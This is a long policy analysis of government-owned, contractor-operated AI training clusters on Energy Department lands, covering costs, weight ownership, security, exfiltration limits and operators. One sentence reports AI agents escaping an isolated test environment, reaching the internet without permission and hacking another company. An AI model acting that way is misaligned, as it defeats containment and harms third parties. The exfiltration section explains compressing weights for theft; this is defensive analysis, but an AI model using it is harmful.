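At three former weapons sites, the U.S. Department of Energy would contribute little besides land. The department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (April 2025) named 16 sites where companies might build data centers under a long lease or an easement, and suggested that the companies could bear all the costs and liabilities. At Paducah, the old enrichment site in Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the energy company NextEra will build and own its power plant. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky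 uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the department had announced a similar project at the Portsmouth enrichment site in March. At Savannah River, the NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data center, but MeriTalk noted that this was not yet an award. Oak Ridge runs Lux itself, but at these sites the government would be a landlord and would presumably have no claim on the models that tenants trained there.

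| Project | Land | Who pays for the computers | Who owns the computers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | Government | Government | Government | Running |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Government | Government, presumably | Government, presumably | Due in 2028 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Government | The department and AMD; split undisclosed | Undisclosed; Oak Ridge leases it | Open to users |
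| Equinox, Argonne | Government | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Still in planning in June |
| Solstice, or its successor, Argonne | Government | Mostly private investors | Undecided | Laboratory collecting ideas |
| Paducah | Government | Private investors | Private; Brookfield or its tenants | Due in 2031 |
| Portsmouth | Government | Private investors, presumably | Private, presumably | Announced in March |
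| Savannah River | Government | Private investors, presumably | Private, presumably | Lease under negotiation |

### What a gigawatt would cost

If the government owned a frontier cluster, it would spend roughly $56 billion per gigawatt, based on the Paducah figures of $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts.

The department has not published how much of the total is for computers. The total appears to include the gas plant and batteries, and it is unclear whether Brookfield's tenants would bring their own chips. Suppose computing equipment accounts for 70 percent, or about $39 billion per gigawatt. If the owner replaced the equipment every five years, it would spend just under $8 billion a year per gigawatt, or $14 billion a year for the whole campus.

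The estimate depends heavily on both guesses. If equipment were only half the cost and lasted six years, the bill would be under $5 billion a year per gigawatt. If it were 70 percent of the cost and lasted four years, the bill would be almost $10 billion. The department's 2025 request asked companies how often they expected to upgrade key components, including chips, which suggests that it did not know the replacement rate.

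Electricity costs much less. A gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which would cost around half a billion dollars at $60 per megawatt-hour. The land and power connections that the department offers its tenants are scarce and useful, but they are a small part of a cluster's cost.

Replacing the equipment for one gigawatt would take about $8 billion, or about a sixth of the department's entire annual budget of about $50 billion. That is six or seven times Argonne's budget. It is also about a third of what the NNSA spends on nuclear weapons and its other work, so Congress could find the money if it treated a cluster as a comparable priority. Meta, which develops its own models, could cover the $8 billion with a little over a tenth of the roughly $70 billion it spent on data centers and other capital projects in 2025.

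The government would also have to spend roughly a cluster's original purchase price again every few years, whereas Congress could pay for a reactor once and then fund its operation. A single inadequate budget would leave the government with an aging machine and a developer that wanted to train elsewhere.

### Why chips are unlike wartime plants

Public ownership made sense for wartime plants partly because they lasted. DuPont ran the Savannah River site for almost four decades, and Paducah enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2013. If Paducah's new data center opens in 2031 and replaces its chips every five years, it will have replaced them six times before the Department of Energy finishes cleaning up the old plant. The department expects to finish in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion.

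The old plants also had only one customer at first. No private firm could sell plutonium, so only the government had a reason to own the machinery that made it. But a developer can move chips from training a new model to serving paying users, and can rent them out or sell them when it no longer needs them. A private owner would earn money from chips that the government might have to leave idle. If the government sold computing time on its chips, its cluster would become partly a commercial business, as uranium enrichment did before the government sold that business to investors.

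A public owner could not rely on resale to recover its spending either. The Defense Plant Corporation recovered only about a third of the cost of its wartime factories, though most had years of useful life left. Five-year-old chips would probably sell for a smaller share of their cost. Officials might also refuse to release storage drives or circuit boards that had handled secret material, which would prevent their sale.

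The analogy works better for the building. Fences, guard posts, thick walls, power lines and shielding against electronic eavesdropping can serve many generations of chips. Commercial owners also have the least reason to overbuild these parts. The analogy is still imperfect, because newer chips need far more power and cooling in the same space. A cabinet of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can draw about 120 kilowatts, several times what most data centers could supply to a cabinet a few years earlier. A government that built for one generation of chips might have to rebuild the cooling for the next.

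### Who would own the weights

Ownership of the building and chips does not determine who owns a model. Developers routinely train models on computers they rent from cloud companies and own the resulting models. But under a management and operating contract, the standard data clause would probably give the government the weights, along with any training code the operator's staff first wrote under the contract.

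A developer would have little reason to accept government ownership of the weights for a model it meant to sell. The government could give a copy to another contractor, which could then use the developer's work to compete with it. The developer might accept government ownership for a model that the government ordered and paid for in full, such as one trained on weapons data, because it could never have sold that model.

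Negotiations over ownership would probably start from the terms of recent agreements. Teams in the Genesis program typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised the program AI tools and computing credits that let researchers use the companies' models. A company can provide this access without handing over its weights.

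OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three weapons laboratories. A company's weights could be stored and used on a machine that the government owned and a contractor ran, while the company apparently still owned the model. OpenAI had trained that model elsewhere with its own money, so the government had no obvious claim to it.

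Lux offers a closer parallel to a training cluster. Arena Physica, which makes AI models that predict electromagnetic fields, plans to train its next one on Lux with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The department has long let companies that pay the full cost of using its research facilities keep their results private. On those terms, a company would buy computing time as a customer and would not sign the contract whose data clause favors the government. A frontier developer could ask for the same treatment, but it would then be a tenant or customer, not the operator, and the government would lose much of the control an operating contract gives it.

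#### Models that both sides paid for

Joint funding would cause the hardest disputes. Developers often build a new model by continuing to train an old one. If a company brought its own model to the cluster and trained it further at public expense, almost every number in the weight file would change slightly, so no one could separate the part the government had paid for from the rest. A contract would have to settle ownership in advance, for example by dividing the rights according to each side's share of the total training cost. Even that would be contentious, because a short, cheap final stage of training can greatly expand what a model can do.

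Defense contracts already have a middle category, called government purpose rights, for technical data and software that both sides paid for. The government can use the material itself and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use. These limits end after five years, unless the parties negotiate another period, and the government can then use or disclose the material as it likes. Five years would cover nearly all of an AI model's useful life, so the company would keep its commercial advantage for most of that time. But a model with no remaining commercial value could still help a hostile state if it were disclosed, so a cluster contract would need to remove the expiry.

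Patent rules matter less, because developers mostly protect their training methods by keeping them secret, and a patent would publish them. A developer would worry more about the standard duty to report each invention to the government, which would put its algorithmic secrets in government files, where more people could see them.

#### Secrecy or sales

Ownership also affects secrecy, because officials generally cannot classify what belongs to a company. If the government owned the weights, it could classify them, and leaking them would then be a crime. But the company could not sell the public access to a classified model, so it would lose the revenue that made it willing to build the model. If the company owned the weights, it could sell access to the model, but the government would have to rely on contract terms and trade secret law to protect the weights.

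The government could get much of what it wants without owning the weights. It might need the right to use the model for its own work and to have another contractor run it in the cluster if the company quit. Neither would require a second copy, and each extra copy gives a thief another target. The company would want the right to take copies out of the cluster to the data centers where its customers use the model. That right is probably the most important term in the agreement, because once one copy leaves, the cluster's security no longer protects the weights from theft.

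The training code would need its own terms, because a researcher who improves a method inside the cluster will still know it when she returns to her company's other projects. A developer would refuse to give the government exclusive rights over such improvements, and the government could hardly enforce those rights. A realistic contract would let both sides use the improvements but limit whom either could tell.

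### A government building with leased chips

If the long-lived parts suit public ownership and the short-lived ones do not, the government could own the building and lease the chips, which is roughly how Lux works. The chips' owner, rather than the taxpayer, then bears the risk that they become obsolete, but will include the cost of that risk in the rent.

Federal budget rules limit how far an agency can rely on leasing. The White House's Office of Management and Budget lets an agency budget for a lease year by year only if the lease passes several tests. The lease cannot run for more than 75 percent of the equipment's useful life, which is three years and nine months for chips that last five years. The payments cannot be worth more than 90 percent of the purchase price, and the lease cannot include an option to buy at a bargain price. The equipment must also be a general type with a private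 market, not built to the government's special requirements. If a lease fails any of these tests, the agency generally needs Congress to provide the full cost at the start.

That last test could conflict with security. Protecting against the strongest states may require chips that encrypt data in ways no commercial product yet does. If a manufacturer made them only for the government, the budget office would treat the lease as a purchase, and the agency would need tens of billions of dollars at once. The conflict would disappear if commercial buyers wanted the same chips, so the government has a reason to encourage a wider market for secure hardware before it builds anything.

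Leasing would also give outsiders a stake in the equipment. Companies often borrow against their chips, so a lender might have the right to repossess machines from a secure site. The contract would have to keep lenders and their agents out and offer them money in place of the hardware. The manufacturer's technicians would still want access for repairs. If the government insisted on destroying used equipment, the leasing company would raise the rent to cover its loss, and leasing would then cost about as much as buying.

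The greatest danger in leasing is that the operator might leave. When DuPont quit Hanford in 1946, the reactors stayed and General Electric took over a working plant. A developer that owned or leased the chips in its own name could take them with it and leave the government with an empty building. An option to buy the chips at market price would pass the budget test and guard against this, provided that Congress had set money aside. It would not secure the staff or the training code, which a new operator would need to continue the work.

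## Who would answer for security

A contract could specify who keeps the chips and the weights without specifying who must protect them from theft. At a nuclear site, the Department of Energy writes the security rules and the operator carries them out. A training cluster could divide the work the same way, but it would have some security tasks that a plutonium plant never had. The oldest nuclear safeguard, counting the material, also would not detect the theft of a file, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

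### Eight security tasks

Nobody has published a contract for a government-owned training cluster, so the last column of this table is an inference from the department's nuclear contracts.

| Task | Nuclear weapons site | Private AI developer today | Possible GOCO arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed guards | The operator or a guard company employs them, with federal power to make arrests | The developer or its data center company hires a security firm and calls the police | The operator employs them; Congress might have to extend the arrest power |
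| Staff vetting | The department investigates people and decides | The developer runs commercial background checks | The department decides on people near the weights, the operator on everyone else |
| Counterintelligence | The department and the FBI, with an officer on the operator's staff | The developer's own team, plus whatever the FBI shares | The same as at a nuclear site |
| Network exits | The department sets the rules; the operator builds and watches the network | The developer sets its own limits | Federal officials set the limit; the operator enforces it |
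| Chip and firmware supply | The operator buys under federal rules; Sandia makes some weapons chips itself | The developer or its cloud company relies on the manufacturer | Federal agencies guard and screen shipments; the operator tests samples |
| Source code | The operator's staff write it; officials decide what is secret | The developer | The operator, under federal rules on who may see and change it |
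| Remote access | Cleared staff connect to classified networks only from other secure sites | The developer decides | Staff connect only from offices that officials have approved |
| Incident response | The operator reports to the department; the FBI investigates suspected crimes | The developer investigates and may call the FBI | The operator contains the breach; federal officials pursue the thief |

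Private developers already do some version of every task. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to its model weights, staff computers could run only approved software, and the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that the first version of these controls would almost certainly have flaws.

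The nuclear sites offer the least guidance on source code, because AI researchers change their code so often. Thiergart and colleagues would let software run next to the weights only after testing and a cryptographic signature, and would forbid interactive coding there. Researchers and AI models doing research could test unreviewed code on confined machines elsewhere in the secure network. If a federal official had to approve every signature, a training run would stop whenever the site office fell behind. Officials could instead approve the signing process, require two of the operator's employees to sign each release, and send inspectors to check that they do.

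Remote work would be much harder to preserve. Under the same draft, every computer that can reach the protected network must be in a hardened room without windows or wireless devices, so staff could work in another city but not at home.

A cluster's operator could hire other firms for several of these tasks, but the split in responsibility for guards and cameras at Y-12 is a good reason to keep the operator responsible for all of them.

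### What a company cannot easily buy

According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, developers underinvest in security because they are racing one another. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. In the last part of its series *Compute in America*, published in 2025, the institute proposed that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI data centers, and demand strong security in return.

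It also listed ways federal agencies could help directly. Intelligence officers would advise the companies, the FBI and other agencies would screen staff, and some agencies would track chip shipments and inspect equipment on arrival.

**Threat intelligence.** States collect flaws in common software that the software's makers do not know about. RAND notes that a Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before the company responsible, and that half of such flaws may stay unknown to anyone else for five years or more. American agencies collect them too, and the National Security Agency reportedly knew about the Windows flaw behind the attack tool EternalBlue for years before the public did. Officials use a federal process to decide whether to disclose each flaw or keep it for spying. An agency might therefore know about a weakness in a cluster's software and prefer to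 say nothing. It would presumably warn a site that held government property sooner, but government ownership would not remove the conflict between protecting the site and keeping the flaw secret.

**Lawful force.** The department's power to arm contractor guards applies to federal property at sites the government owns or has under contract. The literal wording might cover a GOCO cluster. But Congress passed a separate law to arm the guards at the national petroleum reserve, which suggests that a site with no nuclear mission would need one too. The department can also disable hostile drones over certain nuclear sites, while a company that jammed or shot down a drone would probably be committing a federal crime.

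**Counterintelligence powers.** A developer can watch its own networks and question its staff, but it cannot tap a suspected spy's home telephone, as the FBI can with a court order. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests, but allows the government to test employees of some defense and nuclear contractors. These tests are less useful than they sound because examiners can get the result wrong, as they did when they reported that Wen Ho Lee had passed one.

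Companies can hire excellent hackers to test their defenses, but those hackers do not have a state's stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities. The institute wanted a team drawing on the military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI to attack AI data centers regularly with the most sophisticated known methods. A company that volunteered for such a test could keep a bad result secret, but under an operating contract the result would go to officials who could cut the operator's fee.

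The SL5 draft mentions two further advantages for government contractors. Only the government and its contractors can get network encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher standard than commercial ones. The Trusted Foundry program, which supplies securely made chips, is also closed to other companies.

After a theft, an intelligence agency could also try to break into the thief's computers and delete the stolen weights, which would violate American hacking law if a developer did it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended that a government project prepare its response to weight theft in advance. She also suggested reporting dangerous AI capabilities through a copy of a Cold War system that sends urgent warnings straight to the president and other top officials. The Cold War system cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The same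 channel could carry news of a theft in progress.

The government could offer most of this help to a developer in a private building through a contract or an agreement. The power to arm guards is the main exception, because the law ties it to federal property and sites.

### Counting plutonium and copying a file

Staff at a weapons plant know how much plutonium it should hold. They weigh, seal and record each container, and periodically measure everything again and compare the total with the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone might make a bomb, so a thief has to move a substantial object past radiation detectors at the doors. If a container disappears, its shelf is empty, and guards can search for the container and recover it.

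Accounts of nuclear material are never exact. In 1996 the Department of Energy disclosed that, after 50 years, its plutonium inventory was 2.8 metric tons short of what its records showed. It blamed mostly poor measurements and material that had stuck in pipes or gone out with the waste. In 1965 federal inspectors could not explain the loss of roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a private plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, and nobody has settled whether it was stolen. But even with inexact accounts, investigators have a shortage to explain.

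Copying model weights leaves the original file in place and unchanged, so an audit of every authorized copy would not reveal a theft. The government could not get the stolen weights back either, because a thief who returned one copy could keep another.

Operators also cannot lock a model's weights in a vault while the cluster is using them. During training, thousands of chips continuously read and change the weights, and many people need to work on the system. Unlike plutonium, a model may also try to get out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked another company.

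Weapons designs, like model weights, can be copied, so the laboratories' record with secret files is a better guide to how they would protect weights than their record with uranium. Lee's tapes and the flash drive found in Los Alamos in 2006 both held copies. A few hundred pages fit on any drive and pass through any connection, but a frontier model's weights are large enough that a defender can obstruct their transfer.

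Limiting how much data can leave the network also limits theft, even if the defender has not identified the spy or found the flaw in the software. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use.

#### How long a theft would take

The time needed to move the file out is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The size is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the storage each one takes. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, fills 2 terabytes. This is only a plausible round figure, because developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models.

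A thief can first shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes preliminary work suggesting that about 1 bit per parameter is feasible, partly because the thief can retrain the damaged model afterward. That would shrink the 2-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes.

| Limit on all outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 250 gigabytes |
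|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 29 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 289 days |

A defender should plan for theft of the compressed file. At 1 megabyte a second, security staff would have about three days to notice a thief who used the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of it would need about a month but would be harder to spot.

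The limit also has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing, because a thief can send a little every day. To keep the compressed file from leaving within a year, even if nobody noticed the theft, the operator would have to hold all outgoing traffic to about 8 kilobytes a second. At about 4 bytes per token of plain text, that would allow roughly 170 million tokens a day, or about 25,000 words for each of 5,000 employees. This would be ample for written answers but probably not for charts, experiment logs and large amounts of code.

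Researchers have suggested ways to work within a limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary language compresses much better than model weights. In its strictest design, the most capable model stays behind the limit and answers short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the operator remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or move systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area. They acknowledge that limiting output works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need.

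A limit on the network does not stop someone from walking out with a drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 2 terabytes. The SL5 draft therefore calls for two authorized people to be present in the secure rooms at all times and for an escort for anyone without the top level of vetting. The limit is also almost useless for protecting algorithmic secrets, because they are so small. A ten-page description of a training method might take up 50 kilobytes, which could be sent out in a twentieth of a second at 1 megabyte a second.

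Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, but someone still has to set it. At a private developer, an executive who was behind schedule could order an increase. A GOCO contract could require a federal officer to approve any increase. This may be the most useful power the arrangement would give the government, because it would protect the weights even when the operator's managers would rather take the risk.

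### Could officials classify a company's model?

Restricted Data is secret from the moment anybody creates it, and AI has no equivalent category. Under the government's rules for cleared contractors, the government can classify information that a company developed by itself only if the information incorporates secrets the company had already received from the government, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

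Models in the same cluster could therefore have different legal positions. If the operator trained a model for the government under the contract, officials could classify it. If a developer brought its own model and trained it further on weapons secrets, officials could classify the new version, but the developer's original copy elsewhere would stay unclassified. If a developer only rented the machines to train a commercial model, officials would have no clear basis for classifying the weights.

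Nuclear information is an exception. Restricted Data covers the design of atomic weapons regardless of who works it out, so a commercial model that could explain how to build an atomic bomb might contain Restricted Data even if nobody had trained it on classified information. No court has ruled on this.

Two other laws let the government restrict private work without owning it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor not to disclose the contents of a patent application, and several thousand of these orders are in force. The law has little effect on AI developers, who seldom put their most valuable training methods into patent applications. Export controls fit AI better. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to many countries. The department dropped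 the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Congress could create an AI version of Restricted Data, but it would have to define secret weights or methods without covering those that universities and companies publish. It is also unclear how far such a law could go in stopping publication, because the government's case against *The Progressive* ended without a final ruling.

Classification would mainly add control over access before any theft occurs, because only people with clearances may see classified material. That restriction is also its greatest drawback for AI developers. Classification would add less punishment than it first seems to, because stealing trade secrets for a foreign government has been a federal crime since 1996, with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

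### Clearances and foreign researchers

No leading developer publishes the citizenship of its research staff. The best public figures come from the research group MacroPolo, which counted researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The count includes university researchers, is four years old, and records where people studied, not their citizenship. Many of these researchers have probably become Americans since. The figures still suggest that a cluster staffed entirely by citizens would exclude a large share of the field's researchers.

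Normally only U.S. citizens can hold a clearance. A foreigner with rare expertise can sometimes get a limited authorization, but it does not cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data. Naturalized citizens are eligible, though investigators look closely at their relatives and contacts abroad. Since April 2025, a federal law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver. A cluster built inside Los Alamos or Livermore would presumably be covered, even if its work were unclassified.

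Employment law gives an operating contract an advantage. American employers generally may not turn away permanent residents because they are not citizens, but they may do so when a government contract requires it. A developer that barred permanent residents from access to its weights on its own initiative would risk a lawsuit.

The number of people who would need federal clearances depends on how the operator designs the work. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how few people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought so small a number was unnecessary or unworkable. If so small a group is workable, a developer could probably staff it with citizens.

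Everybody else could go through private vetting like the SL5 Task Force's. Applicants would complete a disclosure form modeled on the government's. Investigators would interview candidates for the top two tiers and people who know them. They would check staff again every 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier. Private investigators can use only records lawfully open to them, so they could miss something an intelligence agency knows.

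Federal vetting creates its own risk by putting personal information about everyone with access into government files. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service with such records would know which researchers had debts and which had relatives it could threaten.

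Clearances would do least to protect the methods. A foreign researcher who helped invent a training technique would still know it after being removed from the project, and she might well take it to a competitor or back to her own country. A government that imposed clearances on a working laboratory would therefore have to weigh the spies it might exclude against the researchers it would drive away, and it has no good estimate of either number.

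### Classified computing that already exists

The United States already has a model for secure buildings. Its intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, which officials inspect and accredit before anyone may bring secrets inside. The SL5 draft borrows much of the SCIF standard.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a planned classified data center. The main building would cover about 329,000 square feet, with two computer halls above the power and cooling machinery, and would support 70 to 100 megawatts. A three-story wing next to the halls would house research and support staff, so the people who know the secrets would work in the same facility as the computers. UT-Battelle, the nonprofit partnership that manages the laboratory, runs the project for the government.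 Oak Ridge calls it a strategic partnership project, the Department of Energy's usual name for work that another agency or an outside customer pays for.

A GOCO training cluster would need a similar arrangement on a larger scale. At its full 100 megawatts, the facility would draw about three times as much power as El Capitan and about one-eighteenth as much as the Paducah campus. With the same floor space per megawatt, a one-gigawatt cluster would need about 3.3 million square feet, or 75 acres, all built to the same standard. Denser equipment would reduce that area. Nobody has announced an accredited facility of that size for a single training run.

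Cloud companies offer another option. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate clouds for Top Secret work, and in November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers, some of it for classified use. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced they would offer a similar service. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), CoreWeave would provide its AI platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design, cyber defense and links to the agencies' missions.

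The companies had not yet signed a definitive agreement, and CoreWeave said the rollout would depend on what the agencies needed and what Congress funded. According to The Next Web, the main obstacle is finding sites that can legally house accredited machines, not finding chips. CoreWeave had more than a gigawatt of computing capacity running, nearly all of it outside such sites.

These clouds show that a company can own and run the equipment in a classified facility while the government decides whether it is secure enough. But they mostly serve agencies that bring their own secrets. A frontier developer would be asking officials to protect the company's secrets, and would constantly need to bring in new data and code.

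Think tanks disagree about whether a Department of Energy site would help. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, described the department's land as an opportunity. It urged officials to put security first when choosing sites, work with companies on controls stronger than commercial standards, and let the developers join the department's security research.

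*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expresses more concern about mixing the two. Every company or university that shares data with a laboratory gives attackers another way in, and they will tend to choose the weakest. Also, if a hacker who only wanted commercial AI secrets broke into systems near those that support nuclear weapons, American officials might mistake it for an attack on the arsenal and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would.

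That is a strong argument against putting a frontier cluster inside a weapons laboratory, where it could share networks, buildings or staff with nuclear work. It is much weaker against using an old enrichment site such as Paducah, which no longer has a weapons mission. CSIS also recommended that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack. The companies could have that protection wherever they trained their models.

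## Who would run the cluster, and for whom

When the Department of Energy replaces a laboratory's operator, it mostly needs new managers, because the scientists stay at the site. A frontier cluster would need an operator that could train frontier models itself or attract developers who could. The operator might be a frontier developer, a cloud company hosting several developers, or a university or other nonprofit.

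### A frontier developer

A developer would bring the people who know how to train frontier models, but it would also have products to sell. If the contract reserved half the machine for models the government had ordered and left the rest for the developer's own, officials could easily count the computing time each half received. They would find it much harder to tell whether the developer had put its best researchers on the government's models. Those researchers would have a reason to favor the commercial models, which would affect the value of their shares. Costs would overlap too, since an engineer who fixed a fault in the training software would help both halves, and somebody would have to decide who paid for her time.

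If an AI developer operated the cluster, other developers would probably stay away. The operator's staff would schedule jobs, repair faults and watch the network for intruders, so they would learn how large a rival's training runs were and how often those runs failed. AI companies already guard against each other over much less. jhallard cites reports that xAI staff wrote software with Anthropic's model until Anthropic cut off their access. By choosing a developer as operator, officials would in effect choose whose models the cluster trained.

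Under a management and operating contract, officials could in principle tell the developer which models to train and which requests those models should refuse. Anthropic was able to turn down the Pentagon in February 2026 because it owned its model and the Pentagon was a customer. An operator that trained a model at the government's expense would have a much weaker claim to limit how the model is used. But officials would still depend on the operator's staff. jhallard notes that a model's refusals can be part of its weights, so removing them takes more training, and expects the researchers closest to that work to be the first to resign over it. A developer would probably accept federal direction only on security and on the government's share of the work.

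### A cloud company with several developers as tenants

A cloud company with no models of its own would be more neutral, but most of the large ones either develop models or have invested in a company that does. Google and Amazon both develop models and have invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. CoreWeave does not compete with its customers in this way, but it depends heavily on a few of them.

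Developers already rent machines from competitors, so they evidently accept some exposure. In a government cluster, each developer would presumably want its own section and network. Technicians would still move between sections to repair servers, much as the Soviet spy George Koval moved between compartments at Oak Ridge.

Officials could direct the guards, the limits on outgoing data and the allocation of machines, but they would have no authority over the tenants' models. The cloud company could not take responsibility for a tenant's researcher who gave away a training method, so each tenant would need its own security agreement with the government. Officials would also have to decide which developers got machines first, a kind of choice Thierer did not want them to make.

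In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to conduct frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. Access to scarce chips would be a main reason to join. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending on more computing power, and acknowledged that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites.

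### A university or other nonprofit

A nonprofit would have the least reason to steer the work toward a product. The Federation of American Scientists chose a federally funded center for its proposed testing laboratory partly because such a center would be independent of commercial interests. MITRE, a nonprofit, already runs such centers for the Commerce and Homeland Security departments.

But no university or nonprofit trains models at the current frontier, so this operator would have to host other developers or hire researchers away from them. Hiring would be expensive, and the federation points out that some top researchers own shares in AI companies, which complicates government work. Still, OpenAI's history suggests that a nonprofit could recruit such researchers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and, according to jhallard, attracted leading researchers without offering them much financial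 gain. It later took investors' money to pay for computing, which the government would supply here.

Developers might trust a nonprofit host more than a competitor, though their recent behavior suggests they would still be wary. When Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators in 2026, they worried that the evaluators' staff would pass secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A nonprofit that hosted several developers could not apply the second rule to its own technicians.

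### Could the government dismiss the operator and keep the facility?

If the government dismissed an AI developer as the cluster's operator, most of the developer's researchers would have little reason to stay. They own shares in the company, and they use code that also runs in its other data centers. Weapons designers stayed at Los Alamos through two changes of operator, but they have few other employers.

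If the government owned the chips, they would be the easiest asset to transfer to another laboratory. jhallard argues that a competing laboratory would immediately know how to use new chips and could put an existing data center to work within weeks. Training code can be transferred faster than hardware, but an improvement designed for one model may not work in another, and much of the most valuable knowledge was never written down. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard judges that it had still not rejoined the leading laboratories by early 2026. This is one former insider's view of one company, but it suggests that money alone cannot quickly rebuild a team.

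Researchers change jobs easily, which could also help a new operator. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so the dismissed developer could not stop its staff from joining the new operator, though they could also go elsewhere. A contract could improve the new operator's odds by requiring the developer to leave behind a working copy of its training code and records of its experiments, and to let staff who transferred keep their shares. A developer would resist these terms because the next operator would probably be one of its rivals.

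The threat of dismissal matters more to a developer that does more of its computing at the cluster. A company that trained all its best models there would have a lot to lose, but one with several other clusters could walk away, leaving the government with the last model it had paid for and nobody to train the next. Automated research should make it easier to replace an operator that has to leave its code behind.

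| Operator | Main conflict of interest | Access to rivals' secrets | What officials could direct | What would remain after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Its own products | Rivals would probably stay away | Security and the government's share of the work | The building, perhaps the chips and finished models |
| Cloud company | Stakes in developers, or its own models | Technicians could see traces of every tenant's work | Security and the allocation of machines | The building, perhaps the chips, most technicians and most tenants |
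| University or nonprofit | Staff who may later join a developer | The same as a cloud company, if it hosts developers | Nearly everything, including any models it trains itself | Nearly everything, as at Los Alamos |

### Naval Reactors and federal expertise

Whoever ran the cluster, federal officials would have to understand the work well enough to know when the operator was wrong. At Y-12, federal officials relied on the contractors' own assessments. The opposite case is Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy office responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Its two main laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in Schenectady, are GOCO facilities. Westinghouse was the first operator of Bettis, and General Electric was the first operator of Knolls.

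Admiral Hyman Rickover led the program from the late 1940s until 1982. He interviewed candidates for his headquarters staff himself, preferred young engineers and had them trained in reactor technology. Each engineer was responsible for a part of the technology, such as fuel or pumps. Contractors sent proposals for significant technical changes to headquarters, where the responsible engineer could reject them. Rickover also stationed representatives at the laboratories and shipyards who reported directly to him. The Atomic Energy Commission usually let its contractors decide how to do the work, but Rickover's engineers often decided that too.

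The program moved quickly under this close supervision. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, less than four years after Congress authorized it. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

Several of the program's advantages would be hard to reproduce. It had one customer, its technology changed slowly, and Rickover directed it for more than thirty years. His successors serve eight-year terms. The program's technical skill did not keep its secrets safe. In 2021 the FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer in the program, for trying to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign country. The FBI caught him because that country's government had passed on his offer.

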